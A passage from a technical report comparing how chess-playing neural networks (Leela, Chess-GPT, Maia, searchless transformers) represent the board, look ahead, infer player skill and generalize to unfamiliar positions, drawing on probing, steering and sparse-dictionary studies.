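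Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(position after m) − c(position now))

where π(m) is the layer's probability for move m and c is a concept such as king safety. The later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then used ordinary engine games, rather than puzzles, to compute the direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Shifting layer 13 the opposite way recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network failed 129 puzzles it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

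This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures. But the same shift solved 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than undo an override. Puzzles reward checks and sacrifices more often than normal positions do, so a more aggressive network would probably score better on them for that reason alone. In normal play, the last layer adds about 600 Elo points.

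### What self-play would have taught

The preference for safe moves does not follow from the training target, which is the result of self-play searches that the policy head learns to match. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had generated T82's training data. The correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average, and it received the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the target would therefore have favoured the solution.

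Sandmann and colleagues suggest instead that the preference works well in positions that occur in self-play but carries over to puzzles where it is wrong. The puzzles come from human games and probably never appeared in the training data. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by also training on such positions.

Search also corrects most of these errors during play, so they mainly affect play without search. The full engine found the first move in 54% of forgotten puzzles when it could examine 8 positions, 92% with 128 and 99% with 2,048.

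### Longer mates in BT4

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied BT4, a larger Leela transformer. They measured how often its policy head solves Lichess mating puzzles without search, using 20,000 positions for each mate length up to four moves and 5,000 for mate in five.

| Puzzle | Solved without search |
|---|---|
| Mate in one | 99.6% |
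| Mate in two | 97.0% |
| Mate in three | 89.0% |
| Mate in four | 77.6% |
| Mate in five | 70.7% |

Limited look-ahead would produce such a decline, but longer mates are also less familiar. If a puzzle counts only when every move is right, the scoring also makes longer mates harder, because a mate in five requires the network to solve the mate in four that follows the first move. In that case, dividing BT4's 70.7% on mates in five by its 77.6% on mates in four suggests that it finds the first move about 91% of the time.

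A mate in five ends on the ninth ply, and Cruz found only faint traces of the seventh ply in T82. BT4 is a stronger network and may look further ahead. But it can probably solve many long mates without representing the final position, by recognizing a promising attack and choosing a new move after each reply.

### Tracing one move through BT4

A single activation usually contributes to many computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward layer (the feed-forward layers are the small networks that process each square separately). The substitute for a feed-forward layer computes

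z = TopK(W₁x + b₁), ŷ = W₂z + b₂

where x is the layer's input, ŷ approximates its output, and TopK keeps the 30 largest values and sets the others to zero. Each of the 16,384 entries of z is a feature, and many have a recognizable meaning, such as "there is an enemy knight here". The substitutes for attention layers use features that carry one number from square to square, so Lin and colleagues could trace information across the board. (The report returns to such sparse dictionaries when it compares different kinds of network.)

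To find which features influenced a move, they subtracted one feature's contribution at a time and recorded the change in the move's probability and in later features. They then linked the features with the largest effects into a graph, which they call a reasoning pathway. The graph is approximate because the substitutes leave up to about 40% of the variance in some layers' outputs unexplained.

Their main example is a position where BT4 misses a mate in one. White's queen on h3 can capture the pawn on h7 with mate, because the bishop on d3 protects the queen and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from taking it. BT4 gives Qxh7 a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for fxg7+, a pawn capture with check, and 26.1% for Qxd7.

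The pathway for Qxh7 includes both facts that make the move checkmate. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from its square, d3, to h7. Cutting these connections lowered the move's probability from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that Black's rook defends along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the move's probability fell to 9.3%.

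BT4 therefore had the relevant information but did not treat the mate as decisive. The reason was the g2 pawn, although it can't affect an immediate mate. Removing the pawn from the board raised Qxh7 to 91.7%, and removing only the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalued its defensive position.

The pawn also protects the queen on h3, so removing it gives the network a sound reason to reject fxg7+, which would leave the queen there unprotected. In the published results, the scores of both rival moves fell sharply, which would have raised Qxh7 to about 70% even if its own score hadn't changed. BT4 seems to weigh the mate against the merits of other moves, whereas a program that looked one ply ahead would play the checkmate regardless of the alternatives.

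Lin and colleagues also found look-ahead in BT4, in a puzzle with the same moves as the knight sacrifice on g6. The pathway for the knight move contains features for a rook attack from h4, and attention features carry this information back to g6. This agrees with the results from T82, though it comes from a different network and a method that didn't start from a guess about which squares would matter.

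Their measurements across many positions suggest that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. They compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of the features in the combined sets. Features for the same move also affected each other much more than features for different moves did. A network that searched by comparing lines of play would probably need more interaction between them, although the moves still compete when the policy head turns their scores into probabilities.

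### Move-string models and engine-distilled transformers

All four studies examined Leela networks, and none tested a move-string model such as Chess-GPT or a transformer trained on Stockfish's scores. Jenner and colleagues say only that the network of Ruoss and colleagues may have learned to look ahead, because it is similar to T82 in architecture and strength. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the conflict between look-ahead and learned preferences may extend to such models.

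The available evidence on those models is indirect. Ruoss and colleagues found that shallow networks did much worse on puzzles. Look-ahead could explain this, but so could any other computation that takes several steps. Karvonen's interventions on Chess-GPT concern only the current board. DiffuSearch and the move-string models trained to write out continuations do produce future moves, but their training data contained such continuations, so they don't show whether a network develops look-ahead when trained only to choose or score a move.

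The same tests should be fairly easy to run on the transformers of Ruoss and colleagues. Their padded FEN gives every square its own token, and changing one character adds or removes a pawn. The action-value network evaluates one named move at a time, so researchers could patch the squares of the reply and follow-up to that move.

Chess-GPT is harder to test because its tokens are characters of a game record. No token corresponds to the square h4, and changing an earlier move can make the rest of the game illegal. Researchers could instead edit the board representation in its activations, as Karvonen did, and train probes to detect the follow-up move. Finding nothing in individual tokens would be weak evidence against look-ahead, since a move-string model could store a future move without tying it to any one token.

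## Can the internal representations of the two kinds of network be compared directly?

After 3.Bb5 in the Ruy Lopez, a linear probe can detect the bishop on b5 from Chess-GPT's activations, which is evidence that the network has computed the bishop's position from the moves. The same result on AlphaZero would show only that the network had kept this information from its input, because one of its input planes already has a 1 on the bishop's square.

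### What to compare a probe with

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn this difference into a formal condition. Let f₁ be the part of a network that turns an input x into activations, and let g be a probe that reads some description of the world from them. The network has learned the description only if no equally simple function h gives the same answer directly from the input,

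h(x) = g(f₁(x))

If the probe is linear, h must be linear too. AlphaZero fails the condition for the bishop on b5 because h only has to copy one entry of the input. Chess-GPT meets it because no weighted sum of the characters in a game record gives the board position.

The condition also distinguishes between similar facts. A probe can detect whether a bishop on b5 attacks a knight on c6 by adding the two matching entries of AlphaZero's planes and checking whether the sum is 2, so the network need not have computed anything. But a weighted sum can't determine whether any bishop on the board attacks any knight, because the same squares can hold bishops and knights in combinations that attack each other and in combinations that don't. A probe that could determine this from the activations would show that the network had combined the pieces' locations.

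The natural baseline for a board-input network is therefore a probe on the raw input. This isn't always enough, because an untrained network can also make a concept easier for a probe to read. McGrath and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's input has 7,616 numbers while each block's output has 16,384, so a probe has more numbers to use even when the weights are random. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer using raw-input, untrained-network and random-label baselines. A probe for pieces pinned to their king scored well above all three.

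The usual baseline for a move-string model is a network of the same design with random weights. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained probes for many properties on the sixth layer of both the 8-layer Chess-GPT and an untrained copy. The table gives some of the probes' F1 scores.

| Property | Trained | Random weights |
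|---|---|---|
| Pieces away from their starting squares | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Squares threatened by the opponent | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| A fork of major pieces | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Chess-GPT's score for pins is much lower than its score for threatened squares, but it is better evidence that the network learned something, because most of the threatened-squares score can be reached without any training. Some squares are probably threatened in nearly every game, and castling rights tend to disappear as a game gets longer.

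Check is a special case because PGN marks it with a `+`. Chess-GPT can carry that symbol forward for a few characters without representing the board. The untrained network's score of zero shows only that random weights don't preserve the symbol in a readable form. PGN input therefore gives a model some of the information about check directly, much as AlphaZero's input gives it piece locations. A fair test would include a baseline that reads the most recent characters.

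### From the input to an attack on c6

The Ruy Lopez position shows what each network has to do before it can represent that the bishop on b5 attacks the knight on c6.

| Fact | Chess-GPT | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| A bishop stands on b5 | `Bb5` names the piece and the square | Given |
| A knight stands on c6 | `Nc6` names both, and the network must check that no later move took or moved the knight | Given |
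| The pieces belong to different players | Follows from the order of the moves | Given |
| b5 and c6 touch diagonally | Must be learned from the names of the squares | Given by the grid |
| Bishops capture diagonally | Must be learned | Must be learned |
| The bishop attacks the knight | Combines all of the above | Combines all of the above |

This is an easy case for Chess-GPT, because the last two moves name both pieces. The model could represent the attack without tracking much of the rest of the board. With UCI notation, a model would also have to trace the bishop back to f1 and the knight to b8.

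Recognizing a pin requires information about more of the board. If Black continues 3...d6, the knight can no longer move, because moving it would expose the king on e8 to the bishop. Before 3...d6, the pawn on d7 blocked the bishop's path to the king. To tell the two positions apart, Chess-GPT has to represent that the king hasn't moved and that the pawn has just left d7. AlphaZero's input planes contain the king, the pawn and the empty square, so its network only has to combine them.

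A transformer that reads a FEN is also given the pieces, but like Chess-GPT it has to learn which squares touch.

### Where the information is and whose side it is seen from

Karvonen read all 64 squares from the 512 numbers that Chess-GPT computes for a single token. There are 768 combinations of a square and a kind of piece, but at most 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the directions for different pieces must overlap. This may be why deleting the pawn on c2 from the activations also made other pawns less distinct.

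Maia-3 has a token for every square, each a vector of 1,024 numbers. The same direction can represent "a bishop is here" in every token, because the token's place already identifies the square. A single 1,024×13 table, with about 13,000 weights, might therefore be enough to read the whole board, while Karvonen's 64 tables have about 426,000 weights in total.

This layout also makes features easier to interpret. Monroe and colleagues couldn't make sense of some features in Maia-3 from the positions that activated them most, but could once they saw which squares were active. This method wouldn't work on Chess-GPT, because its tokens are characters of a game record rather than squares.

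Not every network given the board has such a layout, however. Maia-2 processes the board with convolutions, and its transformer then treats each of the resulting 64 channels as a token. Each channel covers the whole board, so no token corresponds to a single square such as b5.

The networks also differ in how they represent the two players. AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the point of view of the player to move. After 3.Bb5 that is Black, so the board is rotated, placing White's bishop on g4 among the opponent's pieces and Black's knight on f3. Chess-GPT reads the same square names whoever is to move. It nevertheless learned to distinguish "mine" from "yours", and Karvonen and colleagues report that linear probes for white and black pieces were unsuccessful.

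Karvonen and colleagues also found a feature in Chess-GPT that was active for a knight on e7 with White to move and for a knight on e2 with Black to move. They suggest it detects an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. If so, Chess-GPT learned to mirror the board for this feature, while AlphaZero's designers built a similar transformation into the input. The evidence is limited to a few positions that strongly activate the feature, and the researchers call their interpretation subjective.

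Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black in their 2026 study of move-string models and used one set of probes for both players' turns. Their claim that the accuracy is comparable to Karvonen's or better holds only for models trained together with the probe. For the ordinary next-token model trained on Lichess games, the probe got 97.0% of squares right, or about two errors per position. Karvonen's best probe made about one error in every four positions. The labels may account for some of this gap, but Balogh and Jelasity also probed the last layer, where the board may already be harder to recover.

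Balogh and Jelasity's choice of labels could also affect their evidence that these models don't use the board. They calculated the direction in which the last layer's activations would have to change to improve the probe's board, and the direction that would improve the next-token prediction. The two directions were almost at right angles, which they took as a sign that the tasks use separate parts of the representation. But two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also almost at right angles. If the model represents pieces as mine and yours, a probe for fixed colours may also be measuring the wrong directions. Repeating the test with mine-and-yours labels on a middle layer would be more informative.

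### Layers left for judging the position

The 8-layer Chess-GPT has two layers left after the point where a probe can read the board accurately, and the 16-layer version has about four. AlphaZero receives the board as input, so it can start computing threats and mobility in its first block. *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm by which a transformer trained on PGN computes the board.

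Chess-GPT begins to evaluate the position before it has finished computing the board. At layer 6, probes identify threatened squares with an F1 score of 0.96 and the squares the player can legally move to with a score of 0.92. For forks and pins, which depend on how several pieces relate to each other, the score is only about 0.67. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that Chess-GPT doesn't represent these concepts linearly at this layer, and say that more experiments are needed to find out whether it represents them at all. They could become detectable in the last two layers.

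Counting layers gives only a rough comparison between architectures. AlphaZero is given the position but needs several blocks to carry information across the board, while a transformer's attention can do this in one layer.

### Facts about the players

Chess-GPT also represents player skill, which AlphaZero doesn't need to compute. Karvonen trained probes to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using positions between turns 25 and 35. The probes were right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model and 69.3% on an untrained one. The game records don't contain ratings, so the model had to infer White's strength from the moves.

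This estimate affects its play. Adding a vector for high skill to the activations raised the 16-layer model's win rate against the weakest level of Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%, and subtracting it lowered the win rate to 11.9%. Subtracting the vector may also have damaged the model more generally, although it still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

Estimating a player's strength helps predict that player's next move. It wouldn't help the searchless transformers, because Stockfish's score for a position doesn't depend on who is playing. It wouldn't help AlphaZero either, because its two players are equally strong in self-play. This difference therefore comes mainly from the training signal, not the input format.

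Results from the Maia networks support this view, because these networks receive the board but learn from human games. Giving a small Maia-3 network seven earlier positions raised its accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and the gains were largest for weaker players. Monroe and colleagues think the earlier positions provide information about the player, even though the network also receives both players' ratings.

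Those ratings also reverse the argument about baselines. Maia-2 and Maia-3 receive players' ratings as input, so a probe that found a rating in either network would show only that the network had kept it. Chess-GPT isn't given ratings, so the same result there shows that it inferred the rating from the moves.

### Scoring a sparse dictionary of Chess-GPT

A probe finds only the concepts that researchers choose in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of features, by approximating each activation vector x as

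x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature, and only a few features are active at once. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 of these dictionaries on the sixth layer of Chess-GPT and as many on Othello-GPT, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features. They wanted to measure the quality of the dictionaries, and board games provide facts to check them against.

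Two scores measure how well the features capture facts about the board, such as a knight on f3. Coverage is the F1 score of the single feature that best predicts each fact, averaged over all facts. Board reconstruction selects the features that are right about some fact at least 95% of the time, counts a fact as true whenever any of its features is active, and compares the resulting board with the real one.

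A dictionary can do badly on the first score and well on the second. Suppose a feature is active only when White has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, and that this is true of 30% of the positions with a knight on f3. As a detector of the knight, the feature has an F1 score of 0.46. Three such features that cover different positions would together detect the knight in 90% of the positions where it is present, for an F1 score of 0.95.

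| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries recovered most of the board without being told what to look for, but less of it than the probes did. Since both methods used activations from the same layer, the gap comes from the dictionaries. A low coverage score therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks a concept. (An appendix gives lower scores for the chess dictionary, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, without explaining the difference.)

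The chess scores exclude pieces on their starting squares, because the length of the game record is enough to predict many of them. A dictionary for the first layer, where the network has computed very little of the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction with these pieces excluded and 0.52 with them included.

Coverage can also look high for common concepts. For whether the player to move can give check, the trained network scored 0.54 and the untrained one 0.52. If a check were available in 35% of positions, a feature that was always active would also score 0.52. Coverage of pins rose only from 0.25 in the untrained network to 0.33 in the trained one, even though a linear probe detected pins much better in the trained network.

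### Concepts in Maia-2 and features in Maia-3

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Maia-2. They trained linear probes for 172 yes-or-no concepts, including control of squares, threats to the king and queen, tactical patterns and the structure of the position. The test used positions where Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one.

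The probes were right 96.0% of the time on average after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about 0.6 percentage points across 11 rating levels, and probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. Maia-2 apparently represents the same concepts whether it imitates a weak player or a strong one, and the rating changes how it uses them.

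Jiao and colleagues tested this by retraining only the output layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. They also trained a sparse autoencoder and strengthened the features most closely associated with each concept. This raised the share to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% when they strengthened randomly chosen features. The probes' accuracy hardly changed.

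These results resemble Karvonen's. He suggested that Chess-GPT computes the board and a range of possible moves in parallel with its estimate of the player's skill, and that the estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. In both networks, the player's strength seems to affect the move chosen more than it affects the representation of the position, even though Maia-2 receives the strength as an input and Chess-GPT has to infer it.

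Monroe and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on the fourth and fifth of Maia-3's eight layers. The transcoder is a sparse dictionary of features that predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input, and features from the fourth layer could also help predict the fifth layer's output. Many of the 8,192 features matched chess ideas such as forks and pins and were most active on the squares involved. To avoid showing only the clearest examples, they published the first 20 features from each layer. They didn't measure how many chess concepts the dictionary covers.

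### Why the scores can't be put side by side

| | Chess-GPT | Maia-2 | Maia-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations studied | One token, 512 numbers | Average over all tokens, 1,024 numbers | Each of 64 square tokens |
| Main result | Coverage 0.48, board reconstruction 0.85 | Probe accuracy of about 96% | Reconstruction error of 1.6% |
| What the result measures | How well features match piece locations | How well probes detect 172 concepts | How well the dictionary reproduces the layers' outputs |
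| Main comparison | Network with random weights | The same network at other ratings | None |

The 0.85 for Chess-GPT refers to reconstructing chess boards, while the 1.6% for Maia-3 refers to reconstructing activations. A dictionary could reproduce a layer's output almost perfectly using features that match no human concept.

Maia-2's 96% can't be compared with Chess-GPT's coverage of 0.48 either. A probe can combine all 1,024 numbers, whereas coverage uses one feature at a time. Accuracy and F1 also treat rare concepts differently. If a concept occurs in 4% of positions, a probe that always predicts "no" is 96% accurate but has an F1 score of zero. Jiao and colleagues' main comparison is between ratings. That comparison doesn't require a baseline from the raw input or an untrained network, but without one the 96% doesn't show how much the network computed.

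Running the Chess-GPT tests on Maia-3 wouldn't be enough, because the board is Maia-3's input and its dictionary would probably reconstruct it well. Pins would be a better target, since neither a game record nor a set of planes contains them explicitly. Probes for pins beat the untrained baseline in both Chess-GPT and the 270-million-parameter searchless transformer, so both kinds of network seem to compute them. But these two networks differ in size, training signal and input, and any of these could cause a difference in their scores.

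### The missing experiment

A matched experiment could use the pair of networks proposed earlier for measuring playing strength, which differ only in whether they read the moves or a FEN. Both would give their answer at a final token, so researchers could probe one vector of the same length in each. They could then probe the other tokens to see how much information the FEN network keeps in the tokens for individual squares.

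The probes after every layer would use the same test positions, concepts and mine-and-yours labels. Each score would appear next to the scores from an untrained network and from the raw input. A third probe, on the true board planes, would show which concepts are easy to read once the position is known. Walker and Lyons have already labelled the positions in a large set of games, and a program could compute the concepts from those labels.

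Scores at each layer could show whether the move-string model first reconstructs the board and then evaluates it the way the FEN network does. If so, its scores for pins and forks should rise in the same order as the FEN network's, but several layers later. If it relies on shortcuts in the game record, some concepts should become readable in earlier layers than the pieces they depend on.

The experiment would also need to edit the networks' activations, and the pin study shows how such edits can mislead. Shifting the searchless transformer's activations along the pin direction changed its predicted values, but an equal shift along the direction for any alignment between a king and a bishop, rook or queen had a larger effect. The recommended move rarely changed. The experiment should therefore apply the same kinds of edit to both networks, compare each with an edit for a related concept, and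 count how often the chosen move changes.

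## What happens on positions unlike the training games?

Most of the tests so far use positions from games between people or engines, which resemble the training data. A network can do well on them partly by relying on common openings and familiar arrangements of pieces. Testing it on unfamiliar positions shows how much it depends on these. A move-string model such as Chess-GPT needs the moves that led to an unfamiliar position, while a network that reads a FEN can start from any arrangement of pieces.

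### Chess-GPT after 20 random moves

Karvonen had Chess-GPT play the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated about 1300, from the normal starting position and from positions reached by 20 random moves. Each score comes from 5,000 games, with a draw counted as half a win.

| Model | Start of the game | Score, unchanged | Score with skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% |
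| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% |
| 8 layers | Normal | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% |

The 16-layer model's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7%, a loss of about 420 Elo points. Random moves sometimes leave one side with a lost position, but because they affect both sides, they would pull the score towards 50% rather than far below it.

Karvonen suggests that Chess-GPT plays badly after random openings because random moves look like a weak player's, and an accurate continuation of a weak player's game contains more weak moves. He tested this with his probe for White's strength, which classed White as weak in 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings. However, the probe has only two strength classes and was trained on normal games, so the result doesn't show that Chess-GPT treats random moves exactly like a weak human's.

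Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. Karvonen averaged the model's activations between turns 25 and 35 over 2,000 games by strong players, did the same for 2,000 games by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference is the skill vector v. During play, he replaced the activations x with

x′ = x + αv

at every token in several layers, where α sets the size of the change. If α is too large, the model produces random characters instead of moves.

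After a random opening, the vector raised the 16-layer model's score from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering about 230 of the 420 lost Elo points. In normal games it added only 2.7 percentage points. Karvonen points out that the average rating in the training games is 1690, above the model's own level. Imitating an average player therefore already takes all the model's skill, so it gains little from imitating a better one.

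Part of the lost strength thus comes from which players the model imitates rather than from a limit on its ability. As for the rest, Karvonen says in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about these experiments, that it is difficult to tell whether the model generalizes poorly to such games or the vector is too crude to bring out all of its ability.

### Weak imitation or a faulty board?

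Chess-GPT might also lose track of the pieces after a random opening. The vector probably didn't correct any such errors, because it acted only on layers 11 to 15 of the 16-layer model, and a probe can read the board accurately by about layer 12. This doesn't show whether such errors explain the playing strength that the vector didn't restore.

Walker and Lyons's largest transformer did worse on random games than on human ones, but made almost no errors in the first 20 moves. A transformer can therefore track the position through a random opening if it is trained to output the position. Chess-GPT was not trained to do this, and it also had to keep tracking the misplaced pieces for the rest of the game.

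Balogh and Jelasity used adversarial move sequences to force illegal moves from every model they trained. They also tried milder opponents after random openings, against a model trained on the same 16 million Lichess games as Chess-GPT. The table gives the percentage of games in which this model made an illegal move or wrongly signalled the end of the game.

| Opening | White plays at random | White plays the model's own preferred legal moves |
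|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | 10.7 | 28.7 |
| 20 random moves | 24.4 | 20.3 |
| 40 random moves | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| 60 random moves | 49.5 | 35.1 |

Against a random opponent, failures rose steadily with the length of the random opening. The last column is closer to Karvonen's test, because both sides play sensibly after the opening. There, failures fell after 20 random moves and exceeded their original level only after 60. This counts against a general collapse in board tracking after 20 random moves, but it isn't conclusive. Random openings often give one side a large advantage, and shorter games offer fewer chances to make an illegal move. A model can also misplace a piece and still choose a legal move, perhaps a blunder.

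Running the board probes on Karvonen's random-opening games would test the two explanations more directly. If the probes remained accurate while the model played badly, errors in its internal board would be an unlikely cause. The probes' training data would need to include some random-opening games, since otherwise the probes might fail even if the model's board was correct.

Another test would keep the board familiar and make only the history strange. Each side could move one knight for ten moves, capturing nothing, and end with it back on its starting square. The record would then begin with 20 pointless moves, but the board would be in the starting position. If Chess-GPT still played much worse than usual and the probes decoded the piece positions correctly, the unusual history would be the cause.

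A third possibility is that unfamiliar positions are harder to judge. Researchers can test this with a network that reads a FEN, because it has no moves to follow and no history from which to infer who is playing.

### The searchless transformer in Chess960

Chess960, also called Fischer random chess, shuffles the pieces on White's back rank and gives Black the mirror image. The bishops must start on opposite-coloured squares and the king between the rooks, which leaves 960 possible arrangements. Apart from castling, the pieces move as usual, but memorized openings are of little use.

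Ruoss and colleagues entered their 9-million-parameter transformer in Chess960 games on Lichess. Its blitz rating was 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots. They conclude that Chess960 positions are too different from the training data for their models to handle.

An ordinary program lists the legal moves for this network, so the drop must come from worse evaluation of those moves, not from illegal moves. Castling may account for some of the drop. In Chess960, it puts the king and rook on their usual final squares wherever they started, and the training data contain no examples of castling from other starting squares. Lichess also rates Chess960 separately from blitz, so the 515-point gap isn't an exact measure of lost strength.

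A network can lose a lot of strength in unfamiliar positions without misreading the move history. Some of Chess-GPT's loss of strength after random openings may come from this unfamiliarity. To estimate how much, one could have the searchless transformer play from the FENs of the same positions.

### Positions removed from the training data

Mészáros and colleagues ran more detailed tests on their own FEN network, whose training data left out positions that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as those where one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network has 270 million parameters and had to choose among all 1,968 moves, legal or not.

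They compared its choices with those of Stockfish 17. The last column of the table covers only positions with at least ten legal moves.

| Test positions | Legal | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
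| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Two kings, 2–4 rooks and 3–15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

Mészáros and colleagues see the high rates of legal moves as evidence of compositional generalization, the ability to apply known rules in combinations that never occurred in training. For instance, a network that has learned how a queen moves can apply the rule to a third queen. The researchers distinguish rule extrapolation, which means making legal moves in unfamiliar positions, from strategy adaptation, which means making good ones.

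The network was much better at making legal moves than at choosing good ones. In the 1,000 puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves, all with a piece pinned to its king. A pin was present in 342 of these puzzles, so its move was legal in nearly all of them. The rules may carry over so well because most of them depend only on the moving piece, its destination and the squares between, whereas judging whether a move is good can require the whole board.

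The puzzles are the fairest test of move quality because they usually have only one good move. When promoted pieces were present, agreement with Stockfish fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%, and the share of puzzles solved completely fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. The much lower agreement in ordinary game positions with extra pieces is harder to interpret. A player with three queens often has many winning moves, so it may hardly matter which one Stockfish ranks first. A comparison with equally one-sided positions from the training distribution would make the lower agreement easier to interpret.

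The 88.8% for Chess960 starting positions is also less impressive than it looks. At most 20 moves are legal at the start, and both Stockfish and the network usually avoid moving a pawn only one square, which leaves about 12. Even a random choice among those 12 would often be in the top ten.

The network opened with a pawn move to d4 or c4 in 72% of the 959 Chess960 starting positions other than the standard one. Stockfish did so in 28% and spread its choices more evenly across the board. The network seems to carry over its preference for these moves from standard chess to positions where they serve less purpose.

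With the armies of knights and rooks, agreement with Stockfish almost disappeared. Such a position has roughly 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would be among Stockfish's top ten about 14% of the time, which is close to the network's rate. Although 90% of the network's moves were legal, there is little sign that it could tell which were best. However, White is so far ahead in these positions that many moves should win, so the network may have played better than the low agreement suggests.

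### Against engines that search

Mészáros and colleagues then had the network play whole games against Stockfish's five weakest skill levels. It scored 61% in standard chess, which put it between levels 2 and 3, and 36% in Chess960, between levels 0 and 1, a drop of about 200 Elo points. Stockfish is a steadier standard than the changing opponents on Lichess because it chooses moves by search in both games and depends less on familiar positions. The network made legal moves 99.4% of the time in Chess960.

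On Lichess, the network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in fast standard games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that it kept up better there because human players also rely on memorized openings, but only 57% of its Chess960 games and 14% of its standard games were against humans. The two ratings also aren't directly comparable, since 1571 was higher than the ratings of 42.9% of Chess960 players, while 1550 was higher than those of 48.5% of players in fast standard games. The network drew 41% of its standard games. Some of these draws were probably by repetition, which it couldn't detect, so it may have drawn games it was winning.

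The hardest variant was Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate and Black by capturing every white piece. The network played Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish that supports chess variants. It made legal moves 96.0% of the time but scored only 15% and finished last.

The network did somewhat better as Black, even though that side has a new objective. The paper's text reports 31 wins out of 250 games as White and 76 out of 250 as Black, but judging by its results table, 76 is the total for both sides, with 45 wins as Black. Mészáros and colleagues say the network learned as Black that capturing pieces is advantageous. Captures are usually good in standard chess too, so this doesn't show that the network recognized the new objective.

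The network was fairly weak even in standard chess. It trained for as many steps as the largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, but with 256 positions per step instead of 4,096, and it learned from best moves instead of action values. A stronger network might adapt better. Stockfish doesn't need to adapt in the same way because it applies the rules exactly and calculates the consequences of moves in each position.

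### What a history reveals

Unfamiliar positions cause different difficulties for the two kinds of network. Chess-GPT can use a game's history to work out where the pieces are and to estimate how good the players are. Karvonen's test changed both kinds of information at once, so it can't fully separate errors about the board from imitation of weak players.

A FEN omits the earlier moves, which carry most of the evidence about the players' strength. An odd position can still suggest weak play, but estimating a player's strength doesn't help a network predict Stockfish's choices. When networks trained on those choices fail in Chess960, the cause is therefore more likely to be the position itself than a low estimate of the players' strength.

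Researchers can also use a FEN to set up any position. They can add a third queen without changing anything else, or test boards that no game could produce. White starts with two knights and can promote at most eight pawns, so it can never have more than ten knights. Some of the boards with up to 15 knights have no legal history, and a model that reads only moves from the normal starting position can't be tested on them.

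### Ratings and recent moves as additional inputs

Predicting human moves is harder without information about the players. Maia-2 therefore takes the players' ratings as input, grouped into 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. Each band has a learned vector that changes the queries in the attention layers, which affects what information the network draws from the board.

Jiao and colleagues selected positions where Maia-2 blunders at a lower rating but plays the best move at a higher one. In these positions, it chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings between 1800 and 1999. Because the positions were selected for this change, the figures don't show how often ratings matter in general.

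Retraining the output layer improved the moves at low ratings even when Jiao and colleagues used only activations from the highest rating band. At ratings below 1200, the retrained layer chose the best move 80.0% of the time. Maia-2 could therefore play better than the players it was imitating, as Chess-GPT could with the skill vector.

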